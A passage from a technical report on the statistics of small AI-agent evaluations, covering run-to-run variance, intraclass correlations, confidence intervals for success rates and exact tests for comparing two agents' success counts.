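The spread is only 1.5 points because each score is an average over 500 tasks. It implies a $\sigma_w^2$ of $500 \times 0.015^2$, or 0.11, which is close to agent A's 0.125. On ten tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would be $1.5 \times \sqrt{500/10}$, or about 11 points. The difference between two passes through those ten tasks would have a standard deviation of 15 points, even if the agent hadn't changed. A rise from 50% to 60% on ten tasks after a prompt edit is therefore very weak evidence that the edit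 helped.

In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most likely next token, did not reduce the spread between runs for any of the six combinations of model and control code. For four of them, the spread was larger. Even at temperature 0, rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests change the output slightly. The setting also lowered the success rate of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature to 20.4% with the same control code.

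Miller advises against lowering the temperature for a different reason, which would hold even if doing so removed all randomness. If a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature 0 turns chances above a half into certain success and chances below a half into certain failure. This removes the variance within questions but raises the variance between them from 1/12 to 1/4. A single pass is therefore exactly as noisy as before, and repeated passes no longer reduce the noise.

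Small differences early in a run can change what an agent does later. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs and found that the first differing token typically came within the first 1% of the run. For DeepSWE-preview with one set of control code, the median position of that token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0. In one example at temperature 0, two runs of a model on a bug in the Django web framework were identical for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

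The example makes the mechanism plausible, but the measurement of early divergence is weaker evidence for it, because two runs can differ in an unimportant word at token 5 and still solve the task in the same way.

Partial scores can vary even more widely. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work in real business applications, with points for each requirement met. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 in three attempts at handling a staff grievance, although the applications started from an identical state each time. On an expense-claim task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time.

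Shi and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how large the spread is on a typical task. They do show that how much the results vary depends on the measure. None of the three attempts at the grievance task met every requirement, so the solution rate was 0% each time, with zero variance within the task.

### Intraclass correlations in real tests

Agent A's intraclass correlation of 0.45 is invented, but studies of real agents have found similar values. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents that handle calls about flights, staff matters and IT problems. They ran four systems five times on each of 213 scenarios, and had a model judge each run three times on the measures that needed judgement. They then fitted mixed models, which are regressions that can estimate several sources of variation at once.

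A program checks task completion by comparing the final database with the correct one. Differences between scenarios accounted for 33% to 47% of the variance in task completion, depending on the system, and differences between runs of the same scenario accounted for the rest. With an intraclass correlation of 0.33 to 0.47, five runs of a scenario give about as much information as two independent runs.

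On the other measures, too, differences between runs accounted for more of the variation than differences between scenarios. The only exception was one system's faithfulness to its instructions and data, where scenarios accounted for 41.9% and runs for 40.4%. The judge's inconsistency accounted for 5.5% to 37.5% of the variation on the measures it graded.

Adding scenarios can still matter more than repeating runs, because these percentages describe single results, and averaging over five runs divides the run part by five. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, scenarios accounted for 41.7% of the variance in task completion and runs for 58.3%. In the five-run average, the run part falls to 11.7 while the scenario part stays at 41.7, so the choice of scenarios accounts for nearly four fifths of the remaining variance.

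Bogavelli and colleagues also argue that three runs per scenario are enough for some of their experiments. They repeatedly drew three of the five runs, and the task-completion scores typically stayed within a range 3.4 points wide. Three runs drawn from a pool of five will resemble the pool's average more than three new runs would, and correcting for this widens the range to about 5.4 points. Both figures apply only to repeated runs of the same 213 scenarios.

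Mustahsan and colleagues measured intraclass correlations with many more repeats. They ran most agents 64 times on each question of GAIA and on 50 randomly chosen questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information from several documents. A model graded the answers, and they had not checked its grades against people's. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.77 across GAIA's three difficulty levels and between 0.50 and 0.74 on FRAMES.

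They recommend the intraclass correlation as a measure of how consistent an agent is, and suggest trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the correlation also rises. Their own results show why this is unsafe. The values of $\sigma_w^2$ below follow from the other figures they report:

| Test | Agent, with web search | Solution rate | $\sigma_b^2$ | $\sigma_w^2$ | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
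| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.30 |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.63 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.174 | 0.063 | 0.74 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.50 |

On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o's results vary less from run to run than GPT-5's, even though its intraclass correlation is lower and Mustahsan and colleagues call its single-run results essentially unreliable. The score from a single pass through the 26 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 6 for GPT-5, although 4 points is large relative to GPT-4o's score of 6.6%. GPT-4o's correlation is low because it fails nearly every question, so its success rate differs little between questions. On FRAMES, GPT-5 is somewhat less consistent than GPT-4o, but most of the fall in its correlation also comes from smaller differences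 between questions. An agent that solved every question in every run would have no variance between runs or between questions, and its intraclass correlation would be undefined.

The intraclass correlation is the right number for working out how much information repeated runs add, but $\sigma_w^2$ is a better measure of an agent's consistency.

The estimation method matters when there are few runs. Mustahsan and colleagues use the variance of the question averages as $\sigma_b^2$ without subtracting the luck left in those averages, which step 3 above removes. With 64 runs this makes almost no difference, but with five it would raise agent A's correlation from 0.45 to 0.50. In their data, the estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions falls from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. This omission is large enough to explain the whole fall.

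Some tests have many runs on few scenarios. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, describes KAMI v0.1, a benchmark of file, spreadsheet and database tasks. Each model has about 240 runs on each of 19 scenarios, or about 4,560 runs in total. Granite 4 Small scored 58.5%, for which the pooled formula gives a standard error of 0.7 points. Roig doesn't report an intraclass correlation. If it were 0.45, as for agent A, the 4,560 runs would give an estimate only as precise as one from about 42 independent runs, and the standard error would be 7.6 points.

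KAMI changes file names, data and other details on each run, so its runs are not pure repeats. This protects against memorised answers and tests each kind of task more broadly, but the variance within a scenario then includes differences between its versions as well as the agent's inconsistency. The randomisation doesn't create new kinds of task, and several of the 19 scenarios are harder versions of others, so the benchmark may contain fewer than 19 independent tests.

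### Scenarios that share a source

Two bug reports from the same software project may need the same knowledge of its code, so an agent that lacks it will probably fail both. Such scenarios are correlated in the same way as runs of one scenario, and the same design effect applies, with $T$ replaced by the number of scenarios per source.

Accounting for clusters of related questions can make the standard error much larger. Miller compared ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three sets of questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.62 points and the ordinary one was 0.86. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was 1.1 times the ordinary one.

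In November 2026, Qiu's *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* tested how well the design effect predicts this loss of precision. One of its data sets was GSM-Symbolic, which produces many versions of a school mathematics problem from one template by changing the details. Qiu drew 100 problems at a time and recorded how much a small model's score varied between draws. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each draw had one version of each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it had ten versions of each of ten templates. The intraclass correlation between versions of a template was about 0.74, so new versions added little information.

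The simple formula, $\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.74}$, predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of 2.8, but the measured factor was 3.5. Most of the gap arose because the 100-template draws used a large share of the available templates, so the draws were unusually similar to one another. When Qiu included this in the calculation, the prediction was almost exact.

Software projects differ much less than templates do. Qiu took the public results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 repositories (collections of code, one per project). The median intraclass correlation within a repository was only 0.034. Choosing tasks from few repositories still had a cost, because a small correlation adds up over many tasks. He simulated tests of 40 tasks and compared them with 40 tasks drawn at random from all 500:

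| Repositories | Tasks from each | Spread relative to 40 random tasks | Worth in random tasks | Coverage of resampling intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 0.96 | 43 | 91% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.10 | 33 | 82% |
| 2 | 20 | 1.25 | 26 | 53% |
| 1 | 40 | 1.16 | 30 | 0% |

The bottom row is unusual because only three repositories have 40 or more tasks. Giving each repository an equal chance of selection also lowered the average score by three to four points, because it changed the mix of tasks.

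The last column concerns coverage, which is how often a method's intervals contain the true value. A 95% interval should have a coverage of 95%. The method here is the cluster bootstrap, a common way to allow for shared sources. It repeatedly draws whole sources at random from those in the test, with repeats allowed, recalculates the score each time and uses the spread of those scores to estimate the uncertainty.

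If we resample whole repositories but have only one, every draw contains the same tasks. The recalculated scores are then identical, so the interval has zero width and misses the true value. Two repositories allow only three combinations, and four still allow too few to show how much repositories differ. In the one-repository tests, an ordinary interval that ignored repositories covered the true value 83% of the time, so resampling repositories did much worse than making no correction.

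Qiu instead takes the intraclass correlation from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage on the SWE-bench samples to 94% or 95%, even with one repository, and using results from three earlier systems worked nearly as well as using ten. On the concentrated GSM-Symbolic samples, coverage for single attempts was between 93% and 98%, but coverage for pass@16, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, fell as low as 76%.

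The correlation also differs between systems. For most of the 129 systems on SWE-bench, it was between 0.007 and 0.073, so an estimate taken from other systems suits a typical system better than an unusual one.

How much information eight scenarios lose by sharing sources depends mostly on the kind of source. Eight scenarios from two repositories, with a correlation of 0.037, give about as much information as seven independent ones. If they are instead four versions each of two templates, with a correlation of 0.74, they give only as much as two or three. A team that wrote its own scenarios usually can't tell which case applies, because it has no earlier results. Qiu recommends a trial with several problems from each of at least 15 sources, which is more sources than an eight-scenario test can have.

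## Confidence intervals for one agent's success rate

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve. With ten results, the approximation can be bad.

Suppose an agent attempts ten unrelated scenarios once each and solves eight. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/10}$, or 12.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from 55% to 105%. If the agent solves all ten, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though ten successes don't prove that the agent never fails.

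Cutting the interval off at 100% removes the impossible values, but the interval still has zero width when the agent solves every scenario. An agent with a true success rate of 90% solves all ten scenarios 35% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate. The interval therefore contains this agent's true rate in only 65% of tests, instead of the intended 95%.

### Intervals that work with ten runs

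The normal interval calculates its standard error from the observed rate, which may be far from the true one. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, avoids this. It contains every true rate $p$ for which the observed rate $\hat p$ lies within 1.96 standard errors of $p$, with the standard error calculated from $p$ itself. Its limits are therefore the solutions of $(\hat p - p)^2 = z^2p(1-p)/n$, where $z = 1.96$:

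$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For eight successes in ten runs, this gives 49% to 94%. For ten out of ten, the lower limit simplifies to $n/(n+z^2)$, or 72%.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes the middle of the Wilson interval as a weighted average of the observed rate and 50%. This is like adding about four imaginary runs, half of them successes. Agresti and Coull's shortcut explicitly adds two successes and two failures, then applies the normal formula. For eight successes in ten runs, the shortcut gives an interval of 48% to 95%.

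The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal curve. If $X$ is the number of successes in $n$ runs and $x$ is the number observed, its limits solve

$$P(X \ge x \mid p_{\text{lower}}) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_{\text{upper}}) = 0.025.$$

For eight successes in ten scenarios, the limits are 44% and 97%. An agent with a true rate of 44% would solve eight or more scenarios only 2.5% of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 97% would solve eight or fewer about as rarely. If $x = 0$, the lower limit is 0, and if $x = n$, the upper limit is 1.

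A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which true rates are plausible before the test. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the distribution after $x$ successes in $n$ runs is

$$p \mid x \sim \text{Beta}(1+x,\; 1+n-x).$$

The 95% credible interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior distribution. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true success rate lies inside it. A confidence interval doesn't support that statement, although people often read it that way.

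| Method | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 55% to 105% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 49% to 94% | 72% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 44% to 97% | 69% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 48% to 94% | 72% to 99.8% |

When the true rate is 90%, the 95% Wilson and Bayesian intervals contain it in 93% of ten-run tests, and the Clopper-Pearson interval in 99%. Ten runs can produce only eleven success counts, so coverage jumps as the true rate changes and can't be exactly 95% everywhere. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% at every true rate, but its intervals are wider. Wilson is a good default for ordinary scores, though the Clopper-Pearson guarantee is worth having for a safety claim.

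With any of these methods, the interval from ten runs is too wide to be informative. Anglin calculates that for a 70% success rate, keeping the interval within 10 percentage points on either side takes 78 independent results, and keeping it within 5 points takes 320.

### When no failures appear

The ten-out-of-ten case matters most when a failure is a harmful act, such as deleting a customer's files or leaking a password. An agent that causes harm in 3% of runs would still complete ten independent runs without causing harm 74% of the time.

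Here the evaluator usually needs only an upper limit, so the whole 5% can go on one side. If the true rate of harm is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n = 10$ it is 26%. Ten clean runs therefore cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, an agent that causes harm one time in four. (The upper end of the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is higher still, at 31%, because that interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.)

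The rule of three approximates this upper limit by $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$.

| Clean runs | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs. The same formula works for successes. In the invented data, agent A failed scenario 8 in all five runs, so the upper limit on its chance of solving it is 45%.

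The rule assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of the same few scenarios are not independent. Suppose an agent leaks a password whenever the inbox contains a certain kind of email, which is the case in 10% of scenarios, and never otherwise. A test on eight randomly chosen scenarios has a 43% chance of including none with that kind of email, and it will then find no leaks however many times the evaluator runs each scenario.

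If an agent completes five runs of each of eight scenarios without a failure, treating all 40 runs as independent gives an upper limit of 7% on its failure rate. Counting each scenario only once gives 31%. The right answer lies somewhere between these figures, but finding it requires the intraclass correlation, which can't be estimated when every result is the same, so 31% is the cautious choice.

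*Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of when language models intervene to protect someone, reports Wilson intervals for 30 results per combination of model and condition. A behaviour that never appeared in 30 results therefore has an interval from 0% to 11.4%. The study used only one written situation, and it warns readers not to use the intervals to draw conclusions about the models in other situations.

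### How the methods perform in simulations

In a simulation the true rate is known, so researchers can count how often an interval contains it. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They calculated intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

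The normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate too rarely at every sample size. Even with 100 questions, coverage was 92.5%. An exact calculation for the same design gives coverage of about 87% with 30 questions, 77% with ten and 50% with three. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed results and uses the spread of their averages, also fell well short of 95%. If an agent solves ten out of ten, every new sample also contains ten successes, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, as the normal interval does.

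The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage at all four sizes, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or the Bayesian method. The design favours the Bayesian method, though, because the simulated rates came from the same uniform distribution the method uses as its prior. With other distributions of true rates, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but this problem shrank quickly as the sets grew.

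Bowyer and colleagues also applied the methods to real results from a test of 20 tasks, in which agents spell words using 26 tools that each type one letter. Some of the normal intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

Arawjo tested more methods in the simulations behind evalstats, the package for small evaluations described earlier. For pass-or-fail results he used twelve true rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 simulated tests for each combination of rate and size. Average coverage of the 95% intervals was as follows:

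| Method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 80 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 96.7% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.7% |

Many of these true rates are near 0% or 100%, where the normal approximation is at its worst. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results, where the normal approximation did better, with 85% coverage at 15 items and 95% at 100. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed at about 96% throughout.

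Average coverage can hide poor results in particular settings. In each method's worst setting, the normal approximation covered the true rate 17% of the time, Wilson 91% and the Bayesian interval 81%. The Bayesian figure probably comes from a true rate of 2% or 98% with ten items. At a true rate of 2%, one success in ten gives a Bayesian interval that starts at 2.3% and so just misses the true rate. This is a reason to prefer Wilson when success or failure is very rare.

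Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, reached the intended coverage on partial scores and ratings, but its intervals became too wide as samples grew. For pass-or-fail data, Anglin found that adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling brought coverage to about 95%. For a simple success rate, however, this method has no clear advantage over the Wilson interval, which needs no resampling.

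Below 15 items, evalstats reports no statistics. This cutoff is mostly a policy choice. Arawjo says it is only loosely based on his simulations, where, at 15 items, it became hardest to control false positives without losing power. He recommends the Wilson interval for samples as small as ten, so an evaluator with ten independent results can calculate a valid interval by hand, though it will be very wide.

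Correctness scores can be fractional, so they need a different method from Wilson and Clopper-Pearson, which assume that every result is 0 or 1. Arawjo recommends a t interval calculated on the log-odds scale, explained below with agent A's results. Miller points out that the formula $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ tends to overestimate the standard error of fractional scores.

### When the normal approximation is good enough

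Miller recommends using the central limit theorem to calculate standard errors and confidence intervals, and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages. Bowyer and colleagues wrote partly in reply, but they disagree with him less than their title suggests. Miller's recommendation is for evaluations with a "large number of questions", and he thinks new ones should have at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation works with thousands of questions.

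With between 100 and 1,000 questions, the accuracy of the normal interval depends on the success rate. For 90 successes out of 100, the normal interval is 84% to 96% and Wilson's is 83% to 94%. For 900 out of 1,000, the limits differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. But an agent with a true success rate of 99% has a 37% chance of getting 100 out of 100, which gives a normal interval of zero width. The normal interval needs plenty of both successes and failures, so no single number of questions is always enough. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a threshold for this reason.

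Miller's advice to use the normal formula is therefore sound for thousands of independent questions, and usually for several hundred if the success rate is not close to 0% or 100%. It is unsafe for the ten or twenty scenarios in many agent tests. Evaluators with pass-or-fail results have little reason to use the normal formula at any sample size, because the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute and does no worse on large sets.

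### Several runs of each scenario

Agent A succeeded in 28 of 40 runs, which gives a Wilson interval of 55% to 82%, close to the normal interval of 56% to 84%. Both intervals are too narrow for the agent's success rate on scenarios in general, because they treat all 40 runs as independent.

The loss of precision can be large. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of strategic reasoning in games, ran repeated trials with the same prompt, game and history of play. It reports Wilson intervals and intervals from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of trials. Across four models, the cluster intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide. Width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the trials provided about as much information as one-seventeenth as many independent trials.

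The simplest remedy is again to treat the scenario averages as the data. With $n$ scenarios, an overall mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$ between the scenario averages, the t interval is

$$m \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution and replaces 1.96. It is larger because $s$ is an estimate and, with few scenarios, could easily be too small by chance. For eight scenarios, the multiplier is 2.365. Agent A's mean is 70% with a standard error of 12.5 points, so the interval runs from about 40% to 100%. With a multiplier of 1.96 it would run from 45% to 95%, but intervals computed that way would contain the true success rate only about 91% of the time, even if the averages were exactly normally distributed.

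The t interval assumes that the scenarios are independent draws from the population the evaluator cares about, and that the scenario averages are roughly normal or numerous enough for their mean to be. Agent A's averages don't look normal, because three are 100%, one is 0%, and none can fall outside that range. The t interval can also extend past 100%, and it has zero width if the agent solves every run. In that case, the evaluator can count each scenario as one success and use the Wilson interval, which has a lower limit of 68% for eight successes out of eight.

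Bowyer and colleagues add that the t method requires the spread of the data to be unrelated to its mean. Pass-or-fail results don't meet this requirement because their variance, $p(1-p)$, depends on their mean, $p$. Scenario averages partly share this problem. In Arawjo's simulations with partial scores between 0 and 1, the plain t interval had coverage of 88% with 15 items and 94% with 100.

Arawjo's preferred alternative, the logit-t interval, had about 95% coverage at every sample size from 15 to 100. It converts the mean to log-odds, $\ln[m/(1-m)]$, calculates the t interval on that scale and converts the limits back, so they always stay between 0% and 100%. If we divide the standard error by $m(1-m)$ to convert it to the log-odds scale, agent A's interval is 36% to 91%, though eight scenarios are fewer than Arawjo tested. The package also has intervals for repeated runs, but he has not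 yet reported how well they work.

Anglin adapts the Wilson interval instead, replacing the number of runs with a reduced effective sample size:

$$n^* = \frac{nT}{1+(T-1)\rho}\left(\frac{1.96}{t_{n-1}}\right)^2.$$

The fraction is the effective sample size from the earlier discussion of repeated runs, which is about 14 for agent A. The squared term reduces this to 9.9 to allow for the small number of scenarios. The 40 runs are therefore equivalent to about ten independent runs, and the Wilson formula with $\hat p = 0.7$ and $n = 9.9$ gives an interval of 39% to 89%.

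Anglin developed the method for texts grouped by writer, much as an agent's runs are grouped by scenario. In simulations with 5 to 50 people, the adjusted Wilson interval had about 95% coverage. The cluster bootstrap did worse, with coverage below 90% when fewer than 20 people wrote about 30 texts each. However, all the simulations used an average success rate of 90% and an intraclass correlation of about 0.1. Agent A's estimated correlation is 0.45, so the results may not carry over exactly.

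Bowyer and colleagues simulated related questions too. They gave each group of questions its own success rate, scattered around the overall rate $\theta$:

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)).$$

A small $d$ means that groups differ greatly. In this model, the intraclass correlation is $1/(1+d)$. With small samples, the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends did not give the right coverage. The only method that did so across all the sizes was a Bayesian model that includes the grouping. It works as follows:

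1. Draw 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from the prior.
2. Weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed number of successes in each group.
3. Resample the values of $\theta$ in proportion to those weights.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for such data, but Anglin's adjusted interval now appears to be one. The Bayesian model's good coverage also depends partly on its prior for $d$, which puts the median intraclass correlation at 0.59. They tried other distributions for $\theta$ but always generated $d$ from the distribution that the model assumes. Eight scenarios provide little information about $d$, so an evaluator who uses this model should check how much the interval changes under a different prior.

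These are the intervals for agent A that don't need a prior:

| Method | Interval for agent A |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation, 40 pooled runs | 56% to 84% |
| Wilson, 40 pooled runs | 55% to 82% |
| t interval, eight scenario averages | 40% to 100% |
| Logit-t interval, eight scenario averages | 36% to 91% |
| Wilson with adjusted sample size | 39% to 89% |

The last three intervals differ mostly in their upper limits, where the plain t interval is least believable. Any of them reflects the uncertainty about how A would do on new scenarios of the same kind better than the pooled intervals do. If only these eight scenarios matter, the relevant standard error is the 5.6 points from variation between runs, and the interval is 59% to 81%.

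## Comparing success counts: chi-squared, Fisher and McNemar tests

Suppose one agent runs once on each of 10 scenarios and solves 8, while another runs once on each of 10 different scenarios from the same pool and solves 5. The 20 runs are independent, as both the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test require. The running example violates this requirement because agents A and B each run the same eight scenarios five times.

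### The chi-squared test on ten runs each

The chi-squared test compares the observed counts with the counts we would expect if the agents were equally good.

1. Together the agents solved 13 of 20 scenarios, or 65%.
2. At that rate, each agent would solve 6.5 of its ten scenarios and fail 3.5. These are the expected counts.
3. Each of the four observed counts (8 and 2, 5 and 5) differs from its expected count by 1.5.
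4. Squaring each difference, dividing by the expected count and adding up gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{1.5^2}{6.5} + \frac{1.5^2}{6.5} + \frac{1.5^2}{3.5} + \frac{1.5^2}{3.5} = 1.98.$$

5. If the agents are equally good, this statistic approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. A value of 1.98 or more has a probability of 0.16. Significance at the 0.05 level takes at least 3.84.

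Step 5 is an approximation because the distribution is a smooth curve, while a few runs can produce only a few values of the statistic. *Alternative Tests for Contingency Tables*, a teaching page from the University of Vermont, gives an extreme case in which two agents make four runs each and succeed four times in total, so the statistic can only be 0, 2 or 8.

With very few runs, the chi-squared approximation can be badly wrong. If one agent succeeds in both of its two runs and the other fails both, the statistic is 4 and the p-value is 0.046. But two identical agents that each succeed half the time would produce such a split, in either direction, 12.5% of the time.

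The usual safeguard is to avoid the chi-squared test if any expected count is below five. This was already customary when the statistician Frank Yates wrote about the problem in 1934. The rule is now often named after William Cochran, who thought the number five had been chosen arbitrarily.

The smallest expected count in the example is 3.5, too low for the chi-squared test under the rule. We can check the rule by listing all 121 possible pairs of scores. With ten runs each, if the agents are equally good, the test gives a false positive at most 4.2% of the time, whatever their shared success rate, so the rule is too strict here. Caution is justified with fewer runs, since the false-positive rate reaches about 6% with five runs each and 7% with four.

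Yates proposed subtracting 0.5 from each difference before squaring it. In the example, the differences shrink from 1.5 to 1, the statistic falls to 0.88 and the p-value rises to 0.35. According to *Alternative Tests for Contingency Tables*, the correction has been falling out of favour for years, but most software still produces it, sometimes without notice. Two evaluators can therefore run a chi-squared test on the same numbers and report different p-values, 0.16 without the correction and 0.35 with it.

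### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's test is the card-dealing calculation from the start of the report. Here, 13 of the 20 cards are marked "solved" and 7 are marked "failed", and each agent gets ten. Of the 77,520 ways to deal them, 27,120 leave the agents at least three successes apart, so the p-value is 0.35. Yates's correction gives almost the same answer because Yates designed it to approximate this calculation.

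Because Fisher's test computes its p-value by exact counting, its false-positive rate never exceeds the significance level. With few runs, the rate is usually far below that level, so statisticians call the test conservative. If two agents have ten runs each and 13 successes in total, the gap between them can only be 1, 3, 5 or 7 successes, with p-values of 1, 0.35, 0.057 and 0.003. Only the widest gap is significant at 0.05, so the false-positive rate for that total is 0.3%. Averaged over all possible totals, it is at most about 1.3%.

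Fisher's test has less power than the uncorrected chi-squared test. If the true success rates are 80% and 40%, Fisher's test with ten runs per agent finds a significant difference 25% of the time, and the chi-squared test does so 42% of the time. With ten runs per agent, the chi-squared test's false-positive rate also stays below 5%.

### Barnard's test, Boschloo's test and the mid-p adjustment

Much of Fisher's conservatism comes from fixing the total number of successes at 13. If the evaluator repeated the study, the total might be 11 or 15. Unconditional tests therefore consider every possible pair of scores. The difficulty is that the probability of each pair depends on the success rate $\pi$ that the two agents share under the null hypothesis, which nobody knows. George Barnard's solution, published in 1945, was to calculate the p-value for every possible $\pi$ and keep the largest:

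$$p = \max_{0 \le \pi \le 1} P(\text{a result at least as extreme as the observed one} \mid \pi).$$

We still need a rule for deciding which results are more extreme than others. Boschloo's test ranks them by their Fisher p-values. Barnard's own method builds the ranking step by step, always adding the result that keeps the p-value lowest. Other versions rank by the chi-squared statistic. All of these keep the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level.

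The mid-p adjustment is simpler. It adds half the probability of the observed result to the full probability of more extreme results. For 8 against 5, this lowers Fisher's p-value from 0.35 to 0.20, but the false-positive rate is no longer guaranteed to stay within the significance level.

In the table below, the second column of results changes the scores by one success each, to 9 of ten against 4 of ten.

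| Test | 8 against 5 | 9 against 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.16 | 0.019 |
| Chi-squared with Yates's correction | 0.35 | 0.061 |
| Fisher | 0.35 | 0.057 |
| Fisher with mid-p | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| Boschloo | 0.20 | 0.023 |
| Unconditional, ranked by chi-squared | 0.22 | 0.023 |

A result of 8 against 5 is not significant under any test. Whether 9 against 4 is significant depends on the test, so the evaluator needs to choose one before seeing the scores.

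*Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) reviews published comparisons of these tests. The best unconditional tests are generally more powerful than Fisher's, and Boschloo's is never less powerful than Fisher's. One comparison averaged power over all pairs of true success rates, and Barnard's own method had the highest average. In another, the mid-p version of Fisher's test had a false-positive rate at or below 5% in roughly 90% to 95% of 3,125 combinations of sample size and success rate.

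Fay and Hunsberger recommend Fisher's test when computing speed matters and an unconditional test when power matters. They accept mid-p tests when a guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate isn't vital. For 20 runs, speed is no reason to prefer Fisher's test, and free R packages include Boschloo's unconditional test, so Boschloo's is a better default for comparing two small sets of independent runs.

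### The smallest p-value a design allows

With three runs per agent, a two-sided Fisher's test cannot give a p-value below 0.10. The most extreme result is that one agent succeeds in all three runs and the other in none. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs succeed, and two of them give all three successes to one agent, so the p-value is 2/20.

The smallest possible p-values for other designs are as follows:

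| Runs per agent | Fisher | Boschloo | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

An evaluator can calculate the smallest possible p-value before running anything. If it is above 0.05, the result cannot be significant, so the test can't show whether the agents differ.

Adding a run can lower a test's power. Fay and Hunsberger give an example with 5 successes out of 9 in one group and 7 out of 7 in the other, where one unconditional test gives a p-value of 0.0496. If the second group gains another success, making it 8 out of 8, the p-value rises to 0.0510. With true success rates of 40% and 90%, the extra observation lowers the power of this test from 61.9% to 53.7%. This happens because the extra run changes the set of possible results, and the new set happens to fit the 0.05 cutoff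 less well. Calculating the power for the exact number of runs planned is therefore worthwhile.

### Why pooling repeated runs can err in either direction

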